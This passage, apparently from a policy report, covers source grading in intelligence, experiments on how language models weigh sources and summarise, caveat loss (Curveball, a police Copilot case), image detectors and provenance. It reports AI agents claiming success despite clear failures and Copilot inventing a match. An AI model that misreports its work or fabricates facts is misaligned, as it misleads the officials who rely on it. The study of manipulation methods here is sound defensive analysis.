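| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

An F means that the source's reliability can't be judged, and a 6 means that the truth of the information can't be judged. They are the last grades on their scales but not the worst. For example, an anonymous account that has just posted its first video gets an F.

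Suppose the agent is a clerk in the neighbour's defence ministry. Case officers have checked ten of the clerk's earlier reports, and nine were right. This record earns the clerk a B, which in the US Army's wording, quoted in Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*, means minor doubts and a "history of mostly valid information". The clerk now reports seeing the missile brigade leave its barracks on Tuesday night. The report fits an intercept from last week that mentioned extra fuel for the brigade, but nobody else saw the brigade leave, so the information is graded 2 and the report goes out as B2.

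On Wednesday a satellite picture shows the launchers in their sheds. The letter stays at B, because one doubtful report does not cancel nine good ones, but the number worsens to 4 or even 5. The clerk also reports hearing from a driver that the brigade has orders to fire. That claim gets its own grade of F6, because its real source is the driver, whose record nobody knows, and there is nothing to compare it with.

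A patient deceiver can exploit both scales. The letter depends on the source's past performance, so a hostile service that controls the clerk can supply true but harmless reports for a few years until the clerk has earned a B. The number depends on agreement with other reports, so the service can raise the grade of one planted report by planting another that agrees with it. The number can also give a poor grade to accurate reports of surprising events. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, cite an older NATO standard that gave a 5 to information in marked conflict with a target's established pattern, which would include an accurate warning of a surprise attack.

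### How people use the grades

Graders should set the letter and the number independently, but they mostly do not. According to a research review by Kelly and colleagues, Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that the two grades tend to match (A1, B2, C3). A 1978 study suggested that graders base the number on the letter, not the reverse. More recent work comes largely from Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, a Canadian defence psychologist who led SAS-114, a NATO research group on communicating uncertainty in intelligence. They suggested in 2019 that B2 is so common because it makes a report look valuable without making the grader look overconfident. They also criticised the labels as vague, since "usually reliable" could mean six times in ten to one officer and nine times in ten to another.

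Some overlap between the scales is reasonable, because a source's record is evidence about its next report. But a reader who treats the letter and the number as separate pieces of evidence can be misled. If the grader chose a 2 only because the clerk is a B, a reader who is reassured by both grades has counted the clerk's record twice.

The people who read the grades are inconsistent too. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, gave US Army captains two tasks. In one, they saw two camps, each with a graded report of a coming attack, and chose the camp more likely to be attacked. In the other, they assigned a probability to each combination of letter and number. A captain who chose the camp with an A3 report over one with a C1 report, for example, should also have given A3 the higher probability. In a third of cases,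 the two answers conflicted or the probabilities were tied, and nearly all the captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) asked analysts to judge the same graded items twice. Their answers were less stable when the letter and number disagreed, as in A5 or E1, than when they matched. The samples were small, and Kelly and colleagues point out that the error measure favours extreme ratings, which analysts tend to give when the grades match, so part of the difference may be an artefact. Unfamiliarity with the scales probably also makes judgments less stable. Only 62 percent of the 74 Canadian and British analysts whom Kelly and colleagues recruited for their own experiment said they knew the scales.

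If mismatched grades really are the hardest to read, deception will be harder to spot. When a trusted agent begins to pass on planted reports and satellite data contradicts them, the analyst sees a mismatched grade such as B5.

### Which sources language models believe

A program could at least apply the scales consistently, provided it weighs sources sensibly. Early evidence, from models that are now out of date, was discouraging. In 2024 Alexander Wan and colleagues found that language models judged a page mainly by its relevance to the question and largely ignored signs of quality such as scientific references. Other researchers found that year that models tended to side with the majority.

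In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people and organisations. The tables in each pair disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth. The researchers measured how far the models' answers shifted when they attributed each table to a source. Attribution did affect the answers, and most models favoured government bodies, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. That order is sensible for a date of birth but risky in a crisis, when the other side's government may be the source of the deception.

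Repetition overrode this ranking. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice and the government's table once, every model favoured the social media user, although the second copy added no information. When they instead named two users at the head of a single table, the models still favoured the government. The models were apparently reacting to repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it. An instruction to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training combined with a prompt cut the effect by almost 80 percent in one small model. These results suggest why the Pravda network's millions of repetitive articles might influence even a model that prefers respectable sources.

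A NATO letter grades a source's record rather than its type. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, come closest to testing whether models use such a record. They gave 13 models two conflicting reports, one from a source that had been right 7 times out of 8 and the other from a source that had been right 4 times out of 8. Then they swapped the two records and left everything else the same. The swap changes a model's choices by 100 percentage points if the model always follows the better record, and by 0 if it ignores the records. They separately asked the models which source had the better record. They also varied whether the reports came from separate observations or a single one.

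| Model | Identifies the better record (%) | Effect of swapping the records (points) | Effect of separate rather than shared origins (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100 | 88 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99 | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 0 | 0 |

All six models could identify which source had the better record, but some hardly used that information. Asking a tool to grade its sources is therefore a poor test, because it may grade every source correctly and then answer without using the grades.

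Zhang and colleagues do not mark either choice as correct, but if exactly one report is true and past accuracy is a fair guide, the source with the better record is more likely to be right. The chance that the better source is right and the other wrong is 7/8 × 4/8, and the chance of the reverse is 1/8 × 4/8, so the odds are seven to one. GPT-6 Sol's behaviour is therefore desirable here, as long as the tool also mentions the one-in-eight chance that the other source is right. Its near-zero score for origins is less worrying than it looks, because in another test, giving a second speaker's report a separate origin changed its choices by 42 points. Newer models are not always better, since the swap had a slightly larger effect on Qwen3.6-27B than on Qwen3.8-27B.

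Style can also mislead a model. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, put four sources into a workplace message thread and had one analyst disagree with the others. In one version, the analyst reported that a company kept 75 percent of its customers, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 74.97 to 75.03 percent, based on 2,400 customers. A sample of that size should give an interval about 3.5 points wide, not 0.06. The study's six models named the flaw at least 95 percent of the time when they reviewed such a claim by itself. In the threads, however, impossible statistics gave the analyst about 74 percent of the extra influence that valid ones did, across three subject areas.

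Pradhan and Goley measure influence as the distance the model's estimate moves from the other sources' average towards the analyst's figure, divided by the distance between the two. In one thread the other sources averaged about 82 percent and the analyst claimed 49. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning included a remark that the interval looked suspicious, but its final estimate was still 52 to 55 percent, an influence of 0.8 to 0.9. A forger who adds a paragraph on methods and a couple of decimal places may have the same influence.

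The obvious remedy is to tell the model what to look for. Pradhan and Goley tried a checklist that named the exact faults, and concluded that prompting makes models sceptical of good and bad statistics alike. With GPT-5.4, though, the checklist cut the influence of impossible statistics by 0.22 and that of valid ones by only 0.04. Two open models relied more on both kinds when given the checklist, and nobody in a crisis knows in advance which faults to list. A vaguer instruction may do almost nothing. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports that when one small model first assessed how trustworthy its documents were, its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose from 85.03 to 85.19 percent.

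### What a tool should attach to each item

The directives and the experiments support keeping much the same record for each item. A tool should create this record when the item arrives and keep it with the item from then on. The record for the clerk's report might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Clerk in the defence ministry, first-hand; report number and link to the original text |
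| Path | Case officer's notes, then machine translation (tool, version and settings) |
| Dates | Event on Tuesday night; report on Wednesday morning |
| Source reliability | B: nine of ten checkable reports right |
| Information credibility | 2, because of last week's intercept; lowered to 4 after Wednesday's satellite picture |
| Access and motive | Office overlooks the barracks; paid per report; hostile control possible |
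| Type of statement | Information; the "orders to fire" are hearsay from a driver, F6 |
| Related items | None known from the clerk, the driver or the same office |
| Grader | Case officer for the letter, analyst for the number, with times |

Agencies could share much of this as data, since ODNI already maintains a machine-readable format for source citations. A model can count the clerk's past successes and find the satellite picture that contradicts the report. But the letter grade should come from someone who knows the clerk, because a list of successes does not show whether a hostile service arranged them. When nobody can judge the source or the information, the tool should enter F or 6 rather than a plausible guess. The record must also be correctable. If the clerk is later found to be a double agent, the service needs to find every item that came from the clerk and every summary that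 used one, or the database will keep supplying them at grade B.

A model may not use a source's record even when the record is attached. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the text included the sources' histories from the start, but swapping them had an effect of only 1 point in one Qwen model and 5 points in another. Restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the effect to 26 and 14 points, respectively. Arranging the same facts as a ledger, much like the table above, added little or nothing. Adding an explicit rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In a third, smaller model, the effect stayed below 1 point whatever the researchers tried.

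## How warnings about a source are lost in summaries

Several people or programs usually shorten a report before it reaches a minister, and warnings are easy to cut. A caveat is a stated limit or warning attached to a report or judgement. Laundering occurs when a doubtful item comes to look well founded because its origin and caveats have been dropped, which can happen without anyone lying.

### One report in five versions

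The clerk in the neighbour's defence ministry passed on a driver's claim that the missile brigade has orders to fire. Here is how that claim might travel.

| Stage | Text | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | "Clerk heard from a driver that the brigade has orders to fire. Clerk has not seen the orders. F6." | Nothing yet |
| Summary | "A ministry clerk with a good record reports that the brigade has orders to fire." | The driver and the F6 |
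| Merged summary | "Several sources indicate that the brigade has taken on fuel, left barracks and received orders to fire." | Which source supports which claim, and the satellite picture of the launchers in their sheds |
| Key judgement | "The neighbour is probably preparing to launch missiles." | The fact that the orders are hearsay |
| Spoken briefing | "They're about to fire." | "Probably" |

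The first summariser had a decent reason to leave out the driver, since no reader has heard of him. But the clerk's good record now seems to support a claim about something the clerk never saw.

Each claim in the merged sentence has a single source, although "several sources" is true of the sentence as a whole. The intercept supports only the fuel, the clerk only the departure, and the driver only the orders. The satellite picture was left out at the same stage because it did not fit the story. The key judgement is then a fair inference from a misleading sentence, and the briefer shortens it again because he or she has less than a minute with the minister.

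A language model can go from the original reports to the key judgement in one step, leaving no intermediate drafts to compare. Dropping the source and the warnings about it also makes errors hard to correct. If the case officer learns next week that the driver does not exist, nobody can tell from "They're about to fire" that the driver was a source for that judgement.

### Curveball

People did all the summarising in the case of Curveball, the Iraqi defector who made up the story about mobile laboratories. The foreign intelligence service that interviewed him would not let the Americans question him. It passed its notes to the Defense HUMINT Service, the human-intelligence branch of the Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. Its officers did not try to vet him because they saw their role as passing on information and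 thought vetting was the analysts' job. But the analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible.

The wording became more certain over two years. In December 2000 analysts wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq had produced biological agents, and added that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents. In September 2002 the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators "we know" that Iraq could make such agents in mobile units. In October 2002 the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies, stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons.

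The estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Besides Curveball, there were three, each with one report. Defense HUMINT had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but did not recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. The estimate also described Curveball as "credible". The word apparently meant that his story was technically plausible, but a reader would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

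Several people had reasons to doubt Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although a foreign intelligence service had said he spoke none. In 2001, images of his supposed laboratory site showed a wall across the path the trailers would have taken, but analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In April 2002, a second foreign intelligence service wrote that parts of his behaviour were typical of fabricators, though it was still inclined to believe much of what he reported.

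The clearest warning came over lunch that autumn, when a representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator. The representative said the service would deny this publicly. The division chief passed the warning to three offices but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had other sources on the laboratories.

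The doubts about Curveball reached a meeting of CIA officials on 19 December 2002. An officer from the same division argued against relying on him, and an analyst argued that his information was detailed, accurate and corroborated. An assistant to John McLaughlin, the deputy director, had called the meeting and sided with the analyst. The assistant's written summary began with the judgement that Curveball was credible, "after an exhaustive review", and did not mention until a later section that the foreign intelligence service might be downgrading him. McLaughlin did not attend the meeting and later remembered only a passing reference to problems with the source.

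The division chief says he warned McLaughlin in person and Tenet by telephone before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, addressed the United Nations on 5 February 2003. McLaughlin does not remember this, and Tenet denies that they discussed Curveball. In any case, nobody told Powell, who had spent days with his staff trying to remove doubtful material from the speech. The criticism had become milder as people wrote it down and passed it upwards.

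The CIA recalled Curveball's reports in May 2004. A presidential commission later called the reliance on him the "primary reason" for the misjudgement of Iraq's biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. His reports had also influenced assessments on subjects about which he claimed no inside knowledge. With full disclosure, Powell would at least have known that he was taking a risk. The outcome might still have been the same, since the service handling Curveball officially stood by his reporting and many unreliable people tell the truth.

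Lord Butler's 2004 review found that warnings in Britain's secret assessments of Iraq had been lost in the government's public dossier of September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee had told ministers how limited the intelligence was. The dossier drew on the committee's assessments but did not make those warnings clear enough, so readers could think the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. The review also criticised the committee for including the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order without explaining what the claim was believed to refer to.

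### The football match in Birmingham

In the West Midlands Police case, the false item apparently never carried a warning that a summary could have dropped. In September 2025 the force was planning for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Its intelligence manager used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain, and Copilot described a match against West Ham United that never took place.

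A letter to Parliament from the chief constable at the time, Guildford (2026), gives the dates. The manager ran the search on 5 September and emailed the result that day to the silver commander, who was responsible for tactics. The commander noted it in the operational plan, and the manager briefed it to the first meeting of the gold group, the senior officers in charge of strategy, on 17 September. By late October it was a plain statement of fact, with a competition and a date, in a written report to the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on the conditions for holding a match.

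The force itself lost track of where the match came from. Guildford told MPs on 1 December that it came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he told them that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Three days later he learned that the force had used Copilot, and he wrote to correct the record. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that he did not deliberately mislead MPs, but that people in the force had disclosed the use of AI internally by 6 January.

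The match probably mattered less than the headlines suggested. On 16 October, the advisory group decided to exclude the visiting fans. The report that mentioned the match was for a meeting on 24 October, which reconsidered the decision. Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that officers had not mentioned the match in their oral briefing on 16 October, though the commanders would have had it in mind.

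Other AI material did arrive before the decision. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax in 2024 also came from Copilot. On 10 October, the gold commander sent the advisory group's chair a letter that included some information from an AI search.

It is unclear how much of the exaggeration came from Copilot and how much from the officers. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the October report. Dutch police told his inspectors that a pro-Palestinian group had apparently thrown one Maccabi fan into a canal, but in the report, Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river. One recorded assault on a taxi driver became "serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers", and one officer's hearing loss became injuries to several officers. The officer who had spoken to the Dutch police typed up his handwritten notes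 eight days later and disposed of the originals, so nobody can compare the two versions.

Cooke also found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence staff, and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in writing the report. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, but it has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

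### What experiments on AI summaries have measured

Scientists, like intelligence analysts, often limit what they claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether language models keep those limits when they summarise research. They had ten models summarise abstracts, had three of the ten also summarise full medical articles, and compared the 4,900 summaries with the originals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people instead of those studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action.

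One paper found that either of two weekly doses of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in a particular group of young patients. In its summary, Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. Summarising intelligence in the same way could turn "two launchers were in the shed on Wednesday" into "the launchers are in their sheds", or a report of troop movements into advice to respond to them.

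The table gives the percentage of texts with a broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and the newer models' summaries of them.

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

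Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may prompt it, but this is a guess. Setting the models' randomness to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 percent, though many chatbots do not let users change that setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But this barely distinguishes Claude 3.7 from ChatGPT-4.5. Claude 3.7 produced 40 summaries with broad conclusions and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, both about twice as many as the originals. ChatGPT-4.5's increase was just large enough to be statistically significant, and Claude 3.7's was not.

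Human summarisers did better than AI in the one direct comparison. Experts had already summarised the full medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts', though the comparison did not include Claude. Those experts were also writing for other experts, and a press officer or a hurried staff officer might do much worse.

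*Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5 percent of abstracts in AI-evaluation research stretch a result about a particular model into a claim about AI in general. Readers could easily do the same with the results of Peters and Chin-Yee, whose newest models date from early 2025. Peters and Chin-Yee also cite an equally old test of news summaries, in which Copilot misrepresented the news 27 percent of the time, GPT models 15 percent and Gemini 34 percent.

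*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that when software shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos, it mainly removed conversational hedges, the equivalents of "I guess" or "sort of". More formal expressions of uncertainty tended to survive. This could matter for intercepts and agents' accounts, because people who are unsure of something rarely put it formally. A summary could sound suitably cautious overall but still turn "I think he said Tuesday, maybe" into "he said Tuesday".

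Models may say less about uncertainty in a crisis. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. It also cites work showing that models tend to give decisive answers rather than hedged ones. Peters and Chin-Yee think this may come from training, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident ones.

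Most of these experiments test a single summary, whereas laundering involves several steps. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) comes closer, describing four attempts to have AI agents do research on their own. The models reported success despite clear failures, and the paper-writing stage then overstated the work's novelty and scope. Four attempts are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that a later stage may amplify an earlier exaggeration.

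Citations do not reliably reveal these errors, as the unsupported claims in Google's AI summaries show. A model can invent a citation, or cite a real document that does not contain the claim. It can also cite a document that does contain the claim but leave out a warning in the same document, which is harder to notice. For example, a summary could state that "The brigade has orders to fire" and cite the clerk's report by number. The citation would pass a quick check because those words are in the report.

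### Remedies and where they fail

A tool could attach a source and a grade to every sentence, so that readers see the grade next to the claim rather than in an endnote. Readers of the 2002 estimate would then probably not have thought that the claim about mobile laboratories had broad support, because they would have seen that it rested on about 100 reports from one defector, whom the Americans could not question, and single reports from three other people.

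Grading each sentence works less well when a sentence combines several items. A cautious rule would give the sentence the worst grade of any item it depends on. "The brigade has taken on fuel, left barracks and received orders to fire" would then get an F6 even if only one of its three claims had that grade. Many key judgements would also get an F6, and readers would soon stop noticing it. Splitting the sentence is usually better, although it makes the summary longer.

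Software can also lock caveats, so that anyone who deletes or rewrites one must record their name and reason. A lock might have kept the "single source" caveat of December 2000 in later assessments of Iraq, or at least shown who removed it. It could not have protected the warning the division chief heard over lunch unless somebody had entered it in the system. Nor does a lock stop people from copying a claim into an email without its caveat, or from keeping a word such as "credible" while its meaning changes. If caveats are never removed, they pile up until officials skip them all, so someone needs the authority to delete trivial ones on the record.

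New warnings about a source also have to be added to older documents that rely on it. The fabrication notice of May 2002 was correct, but it did little good while the report remained in circulation. Even a tool that flagged every document relying on a discredited source could not alert a minister who had only heard the claim in a briefing.

With a link to the original, a reader can open the clerk's report and find the driver within seconds. Requiring a link for every factual sentence would probably have kept out the claim about the West Ham match, since no genuine record of the match existed. But a minister in a crisis is unlikely to open links, and some readers will not have clearance for the original. The link may also lead only to another summary. An analyst who traced Curveball's claims back as far as possible would have reached a foreign service's account of interviews that no American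 had attended.

The last remedy is for a second person or program to check the summary against its sources. *Not too long do read* (2025), which tested very short AI summaries of scientific papers, found the output unstable enough to call for human oversight and checking afterwards. The checker should work from the original reports, because an earlier summary may already have lost the caveats. Checking each sentence of the summary finds additions but misses omissions, because if the summary leaves out the satellite picture, every remaining sentence can still match a report. The checker therefore also has to search the originals for warnings and contradictions missing from the summary.

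If the checker is a language model, the pink-elephant result suggests that simply telling it to avoid inaccuracies may backfire. Narrower questions, such as who saw the event and when, may work better, though Peters and Chin-Yee did not test them. Even a perfect check would show only that the summary matches its sources, so a faithful summary of Curveball's false reports would have passed.

Hughes and colleagues recommend that AI-assisted assessments in Britain use standard wording for caveats about AI and a layered presentation, in which officials receive a plain assessment and can ask for technical detail. Providing detail only on request suits information such as a tool's error rates, but not doubts about a source, because an official who does not know about a doubt will not ask about it.

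Hughes and colleagues also propose short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes decisions. These could help when information is passed on aloud and officials see neither links nor locked caveats. A briefer can include the doubt in the claim by saying, "A driver we know nothing about says they have orders to fire." This takes a few seconds longer to say than "They're about to fire", but the minister cannot easily repeat it without the warning.

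## Checking whether an item is genuine and its confirmations independent

A summary can keep every caveat and still mislead a minister if the report behind it was fabricated, so someone has to check the items themselves. For a photograph or video, this means checking whether a camera recorded it and whether anyone has altered it since. Analysts also look for confirmation from other sources, and must then check whether the confirming reports have a separate origin.

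### What detectors of synthetic images can do

Developers train most detectors on large collections of real and AI-generated images to recognize the statistical traces that image generators leave. The detector scores each new image and labels it fake if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine pictures. Users can also ask general-purpose AI models whether a picture is AI-made, and these models can draw on their knowledge of the world as well. One model, given a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, responded that the sign had survived the wildfire.

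That example comes from *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large test of detectors on fakes that had actually circulated. The study ran 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that people had shared online, and on 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The table shows six of the detectors.

| Detector | Type | Fakes caught (%) | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged (%) |
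|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | General-purpose model | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | General-purpose model | 57.3 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | General-purpose model | 40.5 | 1.7 |
| B-Free | Trained image detector | 36.3 | 3.1 |
| PE-518 | Trained image detector | 22.8 | 1.7 |
| FakeVLM | Language model specialised in forensics | 66.5 | 49.5 |

Gemini did best overall. FakeVLM caught more fakes, but it also flagged half of the genuine photographs. PE-518 averaged 95 percent accuracy on eight earlier test collections but scored 61 percent here, so a supplier's score on a standard test is a poor guide to performance in a crisis. None of the 24 systems tested was a commercial detection service, but *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024.

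Small edits were especially hard to catch. Yu and colleagues had the originals of 20 edited pictures, and in 17 cases most detectors accepted both versions. In one case, somebody had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. No detector told the two versions apart. Removing two missile launchers from a picture of a barracks would be much the same kind of edit.

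The general-purpose models may also do worse in a crisis than in this test. They based some of their answers on watermarks, captions and knowledge of the event, and some of the fakes may have been in their training data. When the researchers cropped away the surrounding post, GPT-5.6-sol's detection rate on the affected images fell from 62 to 34 percent. An hour after a supposed attack, models would also lack information about which buildings are still standing.

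The test also has two gaps that matter for intelligence. It includes only fakes that somebody had already exposed, so the best forgeries are presumably missing. And it leaves out real pictures with false captions, which made up much of the false material in the India–Pakistan clash. A detector will correctly label such a picture genuine, and a hurried reader may take that as support for the caption.

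### Why the false-alarm rate matters

Suppose Gemini-3.8-Flash examines 1,000 images, of which 10 are fake. At the rates in the table, it catches 6 of the fakes and wrongly flags about 16 of the 990 genuine images. Only 6 of its about 22 flags are correct, even though it wrongly flags fewer than 2% of genuine images.

If an adversary floods the feed so that 300 of the 1,000 images are fake, 94 percent of the alarms are right. But the detector now misses 120 fakes, which make up 15 percent of the images it passes. The analyst should then worry most about the images that raised no alarm.

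A likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. It does not depend on how common fakes are. An alarm from this detector is 38 times more probable for a fake than for a genuine picture (60 divided by 1.57), which is strong evidence of a fake. A pass is about two and a half times more probable for a genuine picture than for a fake, which is weak evidence that the picture is genuine. A tool that displays "no manipulation found" as a green tick makes this weak evidence look as strong as an alarm.

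The false-alarm rate can also be far higher than 2 percent. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested detectors on a million genuine smartphone photographs, the kind of picture a bystander would send from a bombed street. The best detector wrongly flagged 39 percent of them after the researchers set its threshold using modern images. Some others that had appeared to raise no false alarms flagged more than half of the photographs when their thresholds were set the same way. For most of the detectors, more processing by the phone did not mean more false alarms, although the heavy processing that phones apply to pictures would be the obvious explanation.

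An adversary can also attack the detector directly. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn that someone with unrestricted access to a detector can learn its weaknesses from its answers and adjust a fake until it passes. They advise suppliers to limit the number of queries and hide the scores. An adversary can also discredit a real picture by running it through an image generator, publishing the near-identical copy, and waiting for a detector to correctly flag the copy. They worry more that people will trust detectors more as they improve, so the fakes that detectors still miss will do the most damage.

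### What a signed record can show

A detector estimates an image's history from its appearance, while a signed provenance record is meant to document it. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft.

A camera that supports the standard writes a record called a manifest for each picture, which can include the device, the time and, later, any edits. The camera then adds a digital signature that depends on both the manifest and the image. Anyone with checking software can test the signature using the signer's public certificate. The test fails if the protected parts of the file have changed since signing.

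A valid signature is meant to show who signed a file and that nobody has altered the protected parts. Young and colleagues stress that it doesn't show the content is true. A camera would correctly sign a photograph of a dummy launcher. If the French photo agency had signed the false pictures it received from SalamPix, the signatures would still have been valid. Conversely, a signature from the Israeli prime minister's office could have shown that the Netanyahu video was an official message, even though its audio was synthetic.

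A missing manifest, the signed record of a file's history, is very weak evidence that footage is fake. C2PA (2025) describes the scheme as opt-in, and most genuine footage has no manifest. Taking a screenshot removes the manifest, and so do some social media sites when a user uploads a file. One remedy is an invisible watermark in the image that points to a stored copy of the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that having both also helps reviewers, because a conflict between the file and its manifest gives them a concrete reason to investigate.

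The security of the standard is also in doubt. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, one of whom works for the National Security Agency, conclude that the system does not meet its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for high-stakes uses. In one example, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The researchers also changed the location in a Google Pixel photo without breaking the signature, because the standard lets manufacturers leave that field unprotected.

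Signed records are probably most useful where a government controls the whole path, such as from its own drones to its own analysts. Young and colleagues think that even then the camera needs secure hardware inside it. For footage from strangers, a valid record is little more than a reason to look at who signed it.

Neither method helps much with agents and intercepts. No detector can verify what a clerk reports, and an intercepted conversation may be staged even if the recording is genuine. The main protection for such items is confirmation by a source that the deceiver does not control.

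### When several reports are one report

Circular reporting occurs when several reports seem to confirm one another but come from a single source. Suppose a clerk in the defence ministry tells a case officer that a missile brigade has left its barracks. The officer's service shares the report with an ally, whose analysts include it in their own assessment without mentioning the clerk. An official also tells a newspaper, which publishes the story. The ally's assessment then comes back through the liaison channel and the newspaper story through the open-source feed. The service's analyst now has three reports, from an agent, an ally and the press, but all three originate with the clerk.

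Intelligence services hide their agents' identities even from allies, which makes it hard to notice when several reports come from the same source. On the open web, reports often share a source because outlets republish articles. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 English-language news articles were near-copies of an article in another outlet. The true figure is higher, because their sample contained only about 28 percent of the collection and many of the matching articles were outside it.

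They then tested whether language models treat copies of a report as independent confirmation. They gave four models false claims about invented people, with one news report of each claim or with three identical reprints from different outlets. In a third version, they added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted as true.

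| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 |

The reprints persuaded the two small models, and the note made no clear difference to them. The increase for the Gemini models was too small to be statistically significant, though Flash already accepted almost any claim after one report, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, true or false, although it had accepted most claims after one report without a note. It apparently took the note as a warning about the story, when it should have counted the three reports as one. Rewording also helped the deceiver, as Pro accepted all the false claims when the three reports used different words.

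These models are old, and newer ones can do much better if they know how the reports depend on one another. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built puzzles in which two sources each issued three reports, and each report was right 65 percent of the time. Because the prompt explained how the reports were produced, each puzzle had an exact answer. When the three reports from a source erred independently, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 gave almost exactly the right probability without help. Telling them to count each source only once made both less accurate, because they obeyed and threw away real information.

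The amount of information in agreeing reports depends on how far they share their errors. In these puzzles, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 3 independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.7 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at a correlation of 0.6, and 1 if the reports were copies. Three reports from a clerk who looks at the barracks on three separate nights are therefore worth more than one report, while a single Tuesday sighting passed on three times is still worth only one. In a real feed, the model is not given the correlation.

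### A worked example

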